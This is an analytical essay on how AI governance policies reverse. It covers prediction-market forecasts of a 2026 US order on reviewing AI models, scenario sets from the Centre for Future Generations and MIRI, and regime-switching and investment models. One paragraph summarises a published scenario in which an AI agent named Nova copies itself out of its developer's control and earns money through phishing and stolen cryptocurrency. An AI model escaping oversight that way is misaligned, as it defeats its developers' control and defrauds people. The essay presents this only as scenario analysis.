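The daily movements are harder to explain. Octagon AI attributes Kalshi's rise on 5 May partly to new voluntary testing agreements between CAISI and three companies, and its fall the next day mainly to the same agreements. Each explanation is plausible on its own, since the agreements might have shown that the White House was serious about testing or made an order unnecessary. But because Octagon AI uses the same agreements to explain both a rise and a fall, its account is weak evidence of what traders were thinking.

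Polymarket's contract for May resolved to No, so the 12 per cent forecast of 17 May scores 0.014. Four days after the forecast, Trump came within about three hours of signing a draft. If he had signed it and the order had met the contract's terms, the forecast would have scored 0.77. The good score depended on a few late phone calls that traders could hardly have predicted.

### Did the June order count?

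After Trump signed the order, the argument shifted to whether a voluntary programme counted as a "review process" for releasing models. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) uses the word "review" in its headline and says the White House had reversed course. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) stresses that testing is voluntary.

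The contract's wording supported both sides. It did not say that the process had to be compulsory, and it allowed one limited to models that posed a cybersecurity risk, which describes the June order fairly well. But it required the government to review or approve a model's *public release*, and under the order officials can examine a model but have no say in whether its developer releases it. The price of 27 per cent two weeks after the signing suggests that most traders expected a No. It is not clear how either exchange settled its June contract.

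This dispute also affects how we should read the May prices. The price of such a contract combines two chances:

price = chance of an order × chance that the order counts

Suppose traders in early May thought an order by the end of June was 76 per cent likely, but saw a 50 per cent chance that such an order would be too weak to count. The price would have been 38 per cent, the same as Kalshi's. A reader who took 38 per cent as the chance of any order would have arrived at half the traders' estimate.

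More money in a market does not prevent disputes over whether the predicted event has happened. Finance Magnates' *Inside the Prediction Markets* describes Polymarket contracts on a "permanent peace deal" between the United States and Iran that had attracted more than $345 million in trades. Traders still disagreed about whether the announced agreement was permanent.

### Scheduled and unscheduled changes

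If elections and public promises make reversals easier to predict, forecasters should have done well on Biden's order and worse on the rest. The table gives a Brier score for one forecast of each event.

| Event | Advance notice | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation of Biden's order | Promise, election date | 88.5%, date unclear (Metaculus) | Yes | 0.013 |
| Veto of SB 1047 | Deadline, governor's remarks | 77%, about nine days before (Manifold) | Yes | 0.053 |
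| New California AI law in 2025 | Governor's veto message | 51%, eight months before (Manifold) | Yes | 0.240 |
| Federal review order by 31 May 2026 | Press reports | 12%, two weeks before the deadline (Polymarket) | No | 0.014 |
| Federal review order by 30 June 2026 | Press reports | 38%, about seven weeks before the deadline (Octagon AI) | Disputed | 0.384 if Yes, 0.144 if No |

The scores fit the hypothesis loosely. Forecasters scored best on the one reversal that a candidate had promised, and got the worst possible score on an order that nobody had scheduled. But some forecasts were made much closer to the event than others. The 77 per cent forecast of the veto could draw on Newsom's remarks, while the California forecast of January 2025 came before most of that year's legislation existed. A fair comparison would use forecasts made the same number of days before each event.

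The veto also suggests that the hypothesis is too narrow. There was no election, but a fixed deadline allowed a clear question and a public remark gave forecasters something to update on. Some unscheduled acts have been foreseeable too. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* cites the publication's earlier prediction that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Within two months of that prediction, he signed his December 2025 order against state laws. State of AI counts the prediction as half right, which is a little generous because the order did not ban those laws. Still, the prediction anticipated the direction of policy a year after the last presidential election. By then, the push for preemption in Congress had publicly signaled that direction.

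The revocation and the June order differed most in how early anyone posed a forecasting question about them. Metaculus opened its question on Biden's order 367 days before the revocation. Polymarket opened its first contract on federal review 29 days before the June order, and only after the story had broken. The Brier score does not penalise forecasters for questions they never considered, so a collection of existing questions will make unscheduled changes look more predictable than they were.

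Forecasts about the summits are even harder to score, because the summits' agenda changed gradually. To score them, someone would have had to ask a precise question beforehand, such as whether the Paris statement would mention catastrophic harm.

### Few questions and thin markets

Five events are far too few to establish how good forecasters are. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60 per cent, and one forecaster says 60 while another says 90. If the event happens, the second forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.16, despite being overconfident. But over many such questions, the first would average 0.24 and the second 0.33. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 40 independent questions of this kind. The questions on AI policy are not independent, since several concern the same bill or order.

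Many of the markets were also small. When Polymarket's June contract jumped to 94 per cent, traders had put only about $1,000 into it, according to Orrery's figures. The next day, hourly readings were around 70 cents, while Struct shows people buying shares at 25 cents. With so little money in the market, one person could move the price a long way, so scenario writers have little reason to treat any single reading as the considered view of a crowd.

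Forecasting sites could produce better evidence by asking the same questions every year, whether or not a change seems likely. They could ask whether a binding federal duty on frontier developers will be in force on a fixed date, with a separate question about voluntary testing to avoid disputes over what counts. They could also ask for separate forecasts depending on who wins the next election. If Metaculus had asked in January 2025 whether Trump would order a federal testing programme for new models within 18 months, we would now know much better how surprising the June order was.

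## Putting changes of direction into scenario sets

Suppose a country's rules for frontier models are either strong (1) or weak (0) in each of four years, and a dangerous AI capability arrives in year 3. The table compares three paths.

| Path | Rules in years 1 to 4 | Average | Rules when the capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Start | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 | Strong |
| Long Gap | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | Weak |
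| Brief Lapse | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | Weak |

All three paths end with strong rules, so they would count as the same future in an end-state scenario. Brief Lapse has the highest average, but its rules are weak in the one year that matters, and only Late Start protects the country.

The average would be a good guide if the capability were equally likely to arrive in any of the four years. It would then equal the chance that strong rules were in force at the time. More generally,

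chance of protection = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + a₄g₄

where a is the chance that the capability arrives in a given year, and g is 1 if the rules are strong that year and 0 if they are weak. If the chances of arrival are 10, 20, 60 and 10 per cent, Late Start has a 70 per cent chance of protection, Brief Lapse 40 per cent and Long Gap 20 per cent. A scenario writer therefore has to think about when the rules are in force and when the danger might come.

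Ones and zeros oversimplify this slightly. In Brief Lapse, the weak year follows two years of strong rules, so some of the testers and their methods might remain, much as CAISI outlasted Biden's order. But if companies can refuse testing, the testers might never get to test the dangerous model.

### The Centre for Future Generations scenarios

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The paper contains five stories about the future of AI, each with two endings. The stories differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how many developers lead the field, the two axes in the Centre's *The future of AI*. Governance is not an axis, but it changes in several of the stories, most often in "Diplomacy".

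In Diplomacy, an AI agent named Nova copies itself out of its developer's control in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly from phishing and stolen cryptocurrency. The American president asks companies to pause new releases. After a summit in 2028, governments jointly fund safety research, and companies resume building more capable models with tighter security. In February 2029, a safety-minded company asks for a ban on models above a certain capability, including those that developers use only internally. The United States and China agree to weaker limits. They stop their companies from releasing more capable models and ban open models trained with more than 10^27 operations, but they don't restrict internal development.

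The story then splits into two endings. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, both governments partly relax their limits, and dozens of countries sign a treaty in 2031 that requires licences for advanced models. A year later the signatories raise the treaty's capability limit, then suspend new licences after an attempted theft of a model. In Unstable Pause, safety research falls behind. In July 2031 the head of the leading company lobbies a newly inaugurated American president to loosen the limits. After weeks of consultation, the president announces a twelve-month pilot in which the company may run a limited number of AI researchers on government-approved projects, and China does the same within days.

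Policy in Diplomacy therefore moves back and forth, but it never quite returns to an earlier state. Companies resume work in 2028 with better security and shared safety research. The 2031 pilot loosens the limits without ending them, so it is a dilution under the definition used earlier. Its date is odd because a new American president could take office in 2031 only if the presidency became vacant, and Özcan and colleagues don't mention a vacancy. A reader who wanted to test a plan against a change of president would have to move the pilot or explain the vacancy.

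The endings do not lead into one another either. The Centre for Future Generations says in its account of the method that Unstable Pause may come to resemble two of the other scenarios: Arms Race, in which the American and Chinese governments run secret AI projects, and Take-off, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. This hints that one scenario could turn into another, but the Centre gives no trigger or date.

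The method helps explain why. The Centre's researchers began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI could speed up AI research threefold, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, had a binding agreement to restrict the most capable models. The answers can be combined in 2^9, or 512, ways. A "yes" on the agreement could mean a treaty signed in 2031, or one signed in 2027, abandoned in 2029 and restored in 2031, which are as different as Late Start and Long Gap.

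The researchers also considered the 2024 American presidential election but set it aside as "upstream", because it mattered mainly through its effects on factors such as export controls and rivalry with China. This was reasonable for a single election whose result they would soon know. But the same argument would exclude all later elections, which are one of the main reasons an American policy might not last until 2032.

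### The tree in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) design their scenarios so that the world can move from one to another. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and believe that the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe. They describe four ways the world might respond.

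| Scenario | What happens | Where it might lead |
|---|---|---|
| Light-Touch | Companies run AI development with little government intervention | A US National Project, an Off Switch, or an agreement between the United States and China |
| US National Project | The American government races to build AI that gives it a decisive advantage | A Halt, if its leaders decide the race is too dangerous |
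| Threat of Sabotage | Rival countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects | An agreement that each side can verify |
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and may then use them | Cautious development, once researchers can justify it |

Barnett and Scher connect the scenarios in a "rough tree" and say that one could draw many more connections. The tree assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step. This assumption keeps the tree readable but leaves out the danger of a path like Brief Lapse, where a country might not get through year 3 unharmed.

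Barnett and Scher work out the move from a National Project to a Halt most fully. Officials would first need warning signs, which might come from tests for dangerous abilities, from traps that tempt an AI system to misbehave, or from failure at an easier task, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. Somebody would then need the authority to stop the project, even though stopping might cost them power. The United States would also have to persuade other countries to stop. Barnett and Scher pose most of this as research questions, so a scenario writer who borrowed the move would have to decide which test result was bad enough to trigger it.

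They also describe a move backwards, in which the United States and China might agree to watch each other's projects while slowly developing more capable AI, but the agreement could collapse into threats of sabotage if one side caught the other cheating. Elsewhere they ask what could turn threats of sabotage into a verified agreement. The world could therefore return to an earlier state, although they do not tell a story in which it does.

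A return to Light-Touch is harder to fit into their account, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. Their categories are also very broad. MIRI's *Summary* of the work describes Light-Touch as similar to the situation in April 2026, but Biden's reporting duty would probably also have counted as Light-Touch, since companies still made the important decisions. Trump could therefore revoke the duty without the world leaving that scenario, and the tree would not show the change, even to a company that had spent money on complying.

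### Four ways to revise a set

A scenario writer can add changes of direction to a set in at least four ways:

1. Attach several routes to each end state.
2. Treat volatility as an uncertainty of its own.
3. Allow moves between scenarios, and state what triggers them.
4. Keep the set as it is, and test each plan against a sudden reversal.

The Centre's ten endings make a good trial for all four.

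A writer can list several routes to the same ending and keep those that would change the reader's situation. In the published route to Licensed Utopia, the release limits of 2029 lead fairly smoothly to the treaty of 2031. On another route, the two governments might drop the limits in 2030, suffer a second incident and then sign the same treaty. The licensing system would look the same in 2032, but companies would have spent a year releasing models that no inspector had approved. A government planning its inspections would need to know which route it was on.

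The route to an end state can also change its risks. MIRI argues that a global halt is more likely to end in lasting authoritarian control if it comes after a US National Project, since one country would have an advantage over all the others. But Barnett and Scher point out that a national project could make a halt easier to arrange at home, because fewer developers would have to stop. The main drawback of adding routes is length, and readers may also skip the extra ones if the ending is the same.

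A writer can treat volatility as an uncertainty by picking one policy and defining what would count as a volatile future, for example one in which the federal government imposes or removes binding duties on frontier developers at least twice by 2032. The Centre could have added this as a tenth yes-or-no question. In its ending called The Agent Economy, AI agents do about 40 per cent of American cognitive work by 2029. Companies could redesign their jobs around one set of rules in a stable version of that ending, but in a volatile version they might keep more human staff in case the government again required people to check the agents' work.

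The drawback is that volatility doesn't specify when the rules change. Long Gap and Brief Lapse each switch between strong and weak rules twice, and so does a path of 0, 1, 1, 0, which has strong rules in year 3. A planner who knows that a future is volatile can expect change, but can't tell whether the rules will be in force when the danger arrives. Volatility would also fit awkwardly into the Centre's method. Its researchers wanted parameters that were as causally independent as possible, and policy may swing because of incidents or rivalry with China, which other parameters already cover.

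For each move between scenarios, the writer has to name an observable trigger, say what carries over from the old scenario, and then continue the story. In Unstable Pause, the end of the twelve-month pilot in 2032 is an obvious trigger. If either government extended the pilot without agreeing to inspections, the world could move towards Arms Race. If the pilot caused an accident, both governments might restore the 2029 limits, though they would keep whatever the AI researchers had discovered in the meantime.

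The writer could not reuse the rest of Arms Race unchanged. In that story the two governments start secret national projects in 2026, and China steals American models in 2027. A world that switched from Unstable Pause would have a hotline between the two presidents and a ban on large open models, so each move needs a new ending, which takes a lot of work. Triggers can also look more certain than they are, unless the writer attaches probabilities to them, as in some quantitative models.

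**A sudden reversal.** The easiest option leaves the stories unchanged. The user picks a plan and a date, and supposes that the policy the plan depends on is reversed that day. In Diplomacy, CAISI approves the release of Nova in September 2027. Suppose a European regulator decides to rely on CAISI's results instead of testing American models itself, and a new president ends the tests on 20 January 2029. The user would then ask how long the regulator would need to replace the tests and what would go unchecked until then.

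The test can be useful even when nobody knows how likely the reversal is. If a backup contract with another testing organisation costs $2 million a year and would avoid a loss of $30 million, it pays for itself once the chance of a reversal is above 2 / 30, or about 7 per cent a year. The regulator only has to judge whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Companies that expect weak rules can run the same test by supposing that a strict duty takes effect overnight. British officials could use it to examine their dependence on American policy without changing GO-Science's scenarios.

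A scenario that specifies only a reversal leaves out its cause, which often brings other changes too. A president who ended federal testing might also relax export controls or try to preempt state laws. The result also depends on the date. A plan that would survive a reversal in 2029 might fail in 2027, before the regulator had found an alternative, so it is worth trying at least two dates, including the one when the plan is most vulnerable.

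### Too many scenarios, or stories that fall apart

The most practical objection is that sets would become too large. The Centre's researchers aimed for no more than ten scenarios to avoid overwhelming their readers. The table shows what each option could add to their set before anyone removes the implausible cases.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Three routes to each ending | 10 storylines | 30 storylines |
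| A tenth yes-or-no uncertainty | 512 combinations | 1,024 combinations |
| Moves from any ending to any other | None | 90 possible moves |
| One reversal test for each ending | 10 storylines | 10 storylines, and 10 tests of each plan |

The 90 extra stories do not all have to be written, and they would be too many to read. The Centre's researchers shortened their own list by excluding pairs of answers that made little sense together. For example, they ruled out an AI arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI could not automate AI research. Excluding one such pair removes a quarter of all the combinations, or 128 of the 512.

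The same approach works for paths. If rules can be strong or weak in each of four years, there are 16 possible paths, eight of which end with strong rules. If a plan depends only on whether rules are strong in year 3, those eight fall into two groups of four, and a writer could cover them with two stories. The writer would need more stories if the earlier years produced something that lasted, such as a trained inspectorate or a dangerous model.

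The second objection is that reversals spoil the story. Readers find it easier to follow events that all push the same way, and a government that keeps changing its mind can look like a trick by the author. Giving reasons for a reversal partly solves this. The pilot in Unstable Pause is believable because the leading company has been pressing for it and both governments fear falling behind. But real reversals don't always have such clear reasons. Trump's cancelled signing and his change of mind twelve days later would have seemed contrived in a story written in 2025.

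A stronger version of this objection is that every added event makes a story less likely. A reversal with an even chance of happening halves the probability of the whole story. This would be a serious problem for a forecast. It matters less for a set like the Centre's, which has no probabilities and exists to test plans, as long as nobody presents the story with the reversal as the expected future.

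Some users need only a few scenarios. A minister may have time to discuss three, and would learn little from a fourth that differed only in the history of one law. A small set can still include changes of direction. The minister would probably learn more about a plan from three endings with one reversal test each than from six endings in which policy never reverses.

For an existing scenario set, the reversal test is usually the best place to start, because it adds no new stories. Extra routes to an ending are worth writing when knowing how it came about would change what a user does. Moves between scenarios suit a set that people will revise every year, since they can check whether a trigger has occurred. Volatility is easiest to include when a team is first choosing its uncertainties.

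### Reversible policies and irreversible events

A government can restore a rule that it dropped, but it may not be able to undo what happened in between. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could become unable to restrain AI, even if they later wanted to. He considers a system in which governments would ban training above a certain amount of computing power, gather AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would make the limit useless, and let other countries check their compliance. He rates 15 developments that could make this system harder or impossible to run.

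| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | Political influence of AI companies; countries refusing inspections |
| Difficult to reverse | 6 | Losing track of AI chips; society coming to depend on AI |
| Almost impossible to reverse | 5 | More efficient training methods; developing or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |

Developing a dangerous model is hard to reverse because models are easy to copy. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. The largest open models fit into about one terabyte, roughly the storage of an ordinary laptop. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and a developer that deleted them all would have no way to prove it to a rival country. If a company trained such a model during the weak year of Brief Lapse, the strong rules of year 4 would have to cover every small cluster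 that could run it.

In Decentralised Mayhem, one of the Centre's endings, a company releases a powerful open model in late 2027, and a research group removes its safeguards that December. In the first half of 2028, governments in the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained above 10^26 operations. A table of conditions in 2029 would show strict rules on open models in all three places, although criminals would still have the model that prompted the rules.

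Better training methods, which cause the drift described earlier, are a slower example. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a government lifts its restrictions on research for two years, then restores them along with its old limit of 10^26 operations, a developer could by then match a model at that limit with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations at the slow rate, or 2.8 × 10^22 at the fast one. The restored limit would no longer stop models of the same ability.

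Reversible decisions can cause irreversible events. Barnett classes a country's refusal to allow inspections as reversible, because its leaders can change their minds. But he also lists the refusal as a possible direct cause of someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model, which he considers almost impossible to reverse. So a scenario writer should not treat a policy as unimportant just because the next government could restore it.

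One solution is to keep two records for each scenario, one for policies and one for events that nobody can undo. Brief Lapse might then look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rules in force | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous model released | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The monotonic assumption is wrong for the first row but right for the second, where a 1 can never go back to 0.

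The second row is hard to date in advance. Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a company trains a model, what it will be able to do. He recommends that governments act early to keep their options open by tracking chips, preventing chip production from spreading to many more countries, requiring developers to report their models' abilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. He thinks these steps would cost relatively little today.

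His ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and he considers only how governments might lose the power to restrain AI. Restraint can also do irreversible harm. If strict rules delayed a medicine that AI would have helped to discover, some patients would die before it arrived. A country that held back could also permanently lose its lead. Those losses belong in the second record too.

The case for tracking chips is easier to accept than the case for a halt, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI turns out to be. A government that regretted keeping a register of chips could close it in a day, but starting one late would mean finding chips that had never been counted.

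## Quantitative models in which governance can switch back

A regime-switching model treats governance as switching between a few distinct states, such as strict and lax rules, and gives each switch a probability. It can cover every order in which rules might be introduced and removed without a separate scenario for each.

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, used this method to study recessions. In his model, the average growth rate of the American economy jumps between a positive and a negative value. Nobody directly observes which state the economy is in, so he also developed a way to infer it from the data.

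AI governance has a similar problem, because outsiders can read a law but may not know how strictly it is enforced. Suppose a strict regulator fines at least one developer in 60 per cent of years, and a lax one in 10 per cent. If an observer considers the two equally likely and then sees a year without fines, they should put the chance of a strict regulator at (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 31 per cent. Hamilton's method repeats this kind of update each period, allowing for the chance that the state has changed since the previous period.

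### A model with two states

In the simplest model of governance, rules are either strict or lax, and next year's state depends only on this year's. Suppose strict rules have a 25 per cent chance of turning lax each year, and lax rules have a 15 per cent chance of turning strict. These probabilities are invented, as are any below without a cited source.

Over a long period, rules must turn lax about as often as they turn strict. If S is the share of years with strict rules, then

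0.25 × S = 0.15 × (1 − S)

so S = 0.15 / 0.40, or 37.5 per cent. A strict period lasts 1 / 0.25 = 4 years on average, and a lax one 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 years.

Most AI scenarios cover too few years for the long-run share to be a good guide, so the starting point matters. The chance of strict rules next year is 0.75 times the chance of strict rules this year, plus 0.15 times the chance of lax rules this year. The table starts from strict rules.

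| Years from the start | Strict rules | Strict, with no lapse so far | Strict again after a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 56.2% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 51.0% | 42.2% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 31.6% | 14.0% |

Strict rules are in force after four years in 45.6 per cent of futures, but only 31.6 per cent of futures have strict rules that never lapsed. Almost a third of the futures that end with strict rules therefore include at least one lapse. A model in which repeal is permanent would give 31.6 per cent for both figures, understating the chance of strict rules after four years by 14 percentage points.

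The two-state model is memoryless, so a rule that has lasted ten years is as likely to lapse as one that is a month old, although the survival studies found that federal programmes usually become less likely to end as they age. The model also gives a government that closed its testing institute a decade ago the same chance of restoring strict rules as one that still has the staff.

### Adding history to the model

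One way to give the model some memory is to split the lax state by whether the institutions behind the old rules survive. Each row of the table gives the chances for the following year.

| This year | Strict next year | Lax with institutions next year | Lax without institutions next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Lax with institutions | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Lax without institutions | 5% | 0% | 95% |

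When strict rules lapse, an average of 1 / 0.50 = 2 years passes before either the rules return or the institutions close. The institutions close first in 0.20 / 0.50, or 40 per cent, of lapses, and strict rules then take another 1 / 0.05 = 20 years on average to return. The average lapse therefore lasts 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 10 years. Strict periods still average four years, so the long-run share of strict years is 4 / (4 + 10), or 28.6 per cent.

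If institutions never closed, the average lapse would last only 1 / 0.30 = 3.3 years, and the share of time under strict rules would rise to 4 / (4 + 3.3), or 54.5 per cent. To reach the same share without keeping the institutions open, a government would have to cut the yearly chance of a lapse from 25 to about 8 per cent, so that strict rules lasted 12 years on average. With these inputs, protecting a testing body looks like a good alternative to protecting the rules themselves.

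The benefit of preserving institutions takes a long time to appear. Four years after a strict start, the chance of strict rules is 53 per cent if institutions can close and 56 per cent if they can't. An analyst who ran the model only to 2030 might conclude that preserving them was hardly worth the money.

The chance that strict rules return also falls as a lapse goes on, because the institutions are more likely to have closed. It is 30 per cent in the first year, 23 per cent in the second and 17 per cent in the third. The model produces this form of hysteresis even though the probabilities in the table never change.

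Classifying a real government can be difficult. The American testing centre, for example, still exists but is weaker than it was, so an analyst could place the United States in either lax state or give each a probability. If the two were equally likely, the chance of strict rules returning within a year would be 17.5 per cent, halfway between 30 and 5 per cent.

### Elections and incidents

Constant yearly probabilities miss the dates when policy is most likely to change. Suppose a country has strict rules at the start of 2027, and a new president takes office in January 2029. The "constant" column uses a 25 per cent chance each year that the rules lapse. The "election" column uses 10 per cent in ordinary years and about 57 per cent in 2029.

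| End of year | No lapse so far, constant | No lapse so far, election |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 75% | 90% |
| 2028 | 56% | 81% |
| 2029 | 42% | 35% |
| 2030 | 32% | 32% |

The two columns agree by the end of 2030 but are 25 points apart at the end of 2028. A company that needs the rules to last only until 2028 should be much more confident under the election version. If the two parties are equally likely to win, the 57 per cent could be an average of 17 per cent if one wins and 97 per cent if the other does. In that case, the analyst should run the model separately for each winner.

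Incidents must be modelled differently because nobody knows their dates in advance. Suppose one year in eight has a serious incident, and lax rules have a 50 per cent chance of turning strict in such a year and a 10 per cent chance in any other year. The average annual chance is 7/8 × 10 + 1/8 × 50 = 15 per cent, the same as in the two-state model. If more capable AI doubled the frequency of incidents to one year in four, the average would rise to 20 per cent.

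Some of the strict rules would arrive only after the harm, so this result is less good for safety than it looks. If one year in eight has an incident, about 42 per cent of the returns to strict rules follow an incident. An analyst who counted only strict years could mistake a more dangerous world for a better governed one, so the model's output should also include incidents.

### Investment when a policy may not last

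The probability of a reversal can change what people do before any reversal happens. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, modelled this effect for economic reforms meant to change what businesses do, for example by getting them to move into exports. A business that moves spends money it cannot fully recover, and spends more to move back if the reform collapses. Rodrik assumed businesses care only about their expected return, not about risk itself, and found that doubt about a reform still acts like a tax on investment.

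When a reversal would be large enough to make a business move back, his condition for investing amounts to

g ≥ ρE + π(E + X)

Here g is the extra yearly return from investing while the policy lasts, E is the unrecoverable cost of entry, X is the cost of exit, ρ is the discount rate (the yearly return the business requires on its money), and π is the yearly chance of reversal. The first term on the right is the cost of tying up the money, and the second is the expected loss from a reversal. If E and X together equal 75 per cent of the capital invested, a 10 per cent chance of reversal raises the return a business requires by 7.5 percentage points a year, and a 20 per cent chance raises it by 15 points.

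Rodrik argued that doubt about whether a sensible reform will last can even make it reduce investment. In one of his examples, a reform that raises returns by 10 points reduces investment if the yearly chance of collapse exceeds 13.3 per cent. This result doesn't follow from his model, in which a reversal only restores the old tax. A business that gets a few better years before the old conditions return is no worse off than if the reform had never happened. Doubt can remove most of the reform's benefit, but the reform would reduce investment only if there were a separate cost.

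The same formula can describe an AI laboratory's decision to spend on compliance. Suppose a law requires safety tests, and the laboratory can either pay outside testers $12 million a year or build its own team. The team costs $20 million to set up and $6 million a year to run, so it saves $6 million a year while the law lasts. Closing it would cost $5 million, and the laboratory discounts future money at 10 per cent a year. The team is worth building if

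6 ≥ 0.10 × 20 + π × (20 + 5)

which holds only if π is 16 per cent or less. With a 5 per cent chance of repeal, the required saving is $3.25 million, and the laboratory builds the team. With a 25 per cent chance, the required saving is $8.25 million, and it hires the outside testers. It obeys the law either way, but in the second case it has no team of its own, and less to lose if legislators repeal the law.

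The formula makes a version of the monotonic assumption, because Rodrik supposed that a collapsed reform would not revive, at least not soon or in the same form. The testing law might instead have a 25 per cent yearly chance of repeal and, once repealed, a 15 per cent yearly chance of returning. At a 10 per cent discount rate, permanent savings of $1 a year are worth $10 today. If the rules start out strict, strict years account for half of that value, or $5. The team's savings are then worth 5 × $6 million = $30 million, well above the $20 million setup cost.

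To get those savings, the laboratory has to keep the team available through the lax years. If that costs $2 million a year, it reduces the value by 5 × 2 = $10 million, to exactly the setup cost. So cheap preparations, such as written procedures and testing software, can be worth making even when the law is likely to lapse, because they will be useful if it returns. Specialist staff are harder to justify because they need salaries throughout.

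Rodrik also considered the case where investment makes a reform less likely to be reversed, because businesses that have invested in response to it lobby to keep it. Suppose several laboratories face the decision above, and the yearly chance of repeal is 25 per cent if none of them has built a team but 10 per cent if all have. If each expects the others to wait, all will wait, because 25 per cent is above the 16 per cent limit, but they will all build if each expects the others to do so. Whether the law is fragile or fairly secure could therefore depend on what the laboratories expect of each other.

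*Believe Me When I Say Green!* (Campiglio, Lamperti and Terranova, 2024) models a similar loop in climate policy. A government announces future carbon prices, which are charges on emissions, but may abandon the plan if the transition looks too risky. Firms differ in how far they believe the announcement. When the plan is ambitious but the government's commitment is weak, sceptical firms can keep investing in polluting equipment, which makes the transition riskier and further weakens the government's credibility. An AI law might fail in the same way if laboratories expected the government to retreat and did not prepare to comply.

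### Expected changes can also speed things up

Uncertain policy sometimes speeds up investment instead of delaying it. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* (Hassett and Metcalf, 1999) compares taxes that drift continually by small random amounts with taxes that stay constant and then jump. When taxes jump, expecting a switch can reduce the gain from waiting, and greater uncertainty can bring investment forward. For example, a firm that may lose a tax credit has reason to buy its machines while it can still claim the credit.

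The two results differ largely because the benefits arrive at different times. A testing team saves the laboratory money only while the law lasts, so fear of repeal discourages the laboratory from investing in one. A tax credit pays out when the firm invests, so a firm that fears losing the credit has reason to invest sooner. A developer that expected a limit on large training runs might likewise start its largest run early. A model in which companies react only after rules change would leave out that rush, which could be the most dangerous effect of announcing the limit.

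Stokey's *Wait-and-See Investment Options Under Policy Uncertainty* models firms that face a possible one-time tax change. The firms stop investing until they know the outcome, then carry out the postponed projects in a temporary boom. A slump in spending on AI compliance before a repeal vote would therefore be weak evidence that companies had permanently abandoned compliance.

The timing of policy changes also matters. Brusco and Glass show that expected after-tax returns fall if taxes tend to be high when a firm is most productive. They estimate that taxes in practice tend to be lower at those times, which affects investment much as a subsidy of about 1 per cent would. AI rules might follow the first pattern, because a powerful new model could be very profitable and also prompt strict rules. Developers would then lose more than if equally strict rules arrived at random.

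### How existing AI models treat policy

Quantitative models of AI progress often leave governance out or keep it fixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built one of the most detailed economic models, *GATE* (2025). Users choose assumptions about computing, research and labour, and the model calculates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth, which pays for more investment. Users can also cap the largest training runs to simulate regulation, or tax hardware to slow the growth of computing power. But they set the cap or tax as an input, and no event in the model leads a government to repeal it.

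Averaging the results of running *GATE* once with a cap and once without would poorly approximate switching between the two policies. Suppose the largest training run grows fourfold in each lax year and doesn't grow in a strict one. After four years, it would be 256 times its original size under lax rules and unchanged under strict ones, for an average of about 128 times. With two strict years and two lax years, it would reach only 4 × 4 = 16 times its original size.

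*GATE* calculates the choices of a single planner who wants to maximise the long-run value of consumption. This keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out competition between AI companies. An optional feature makes the planner unsure what share of tasks AI will ever be able to automate. The planner starts with several possible answers, only one of which is full automation, and drops those that new results contradict. A modeller could use a similar design for uncertainty about policy, but the planner would have to be able to bring back possibilities it had ruled out. The true share of tasks stays fixed while the planner learns it, whereas rules that the planner had correctly learned were lax could become strict a year later.

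Epoch says that later versions of the model may include regulations that restrict automation in some occupations, such as law. If those regulations could also lapse, a user could test how much growth depends on their timing.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will be able to do all of a developer's coding, then all of its research, and eventually surpass humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The December 2025 description covers computing power, human labour and the quality of AI's research decisions, but mentions no policy variable. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project described its forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", so they exclude any slowdown governments might impose. But in an essay that July, its researchers recommended a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First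 look* (2026).

Separating the technical question from the political one is reasonable, as long as readers notice the condition. A scenario writer can then add a simple governance model. Suppose a milestone is four years away at full speed, and strict rules halve the pace. If rules are strict in 37.5 per cent of years, progress averages 81 per cent of full speed (1 − 0.5 × 0.375), and the milestone takes about 4.9 years. Under permanently strict rules, it would take eight years. This rough method ignores developers who rush ahead of an expected rule, and the order of strict and lax years could move the date either way.

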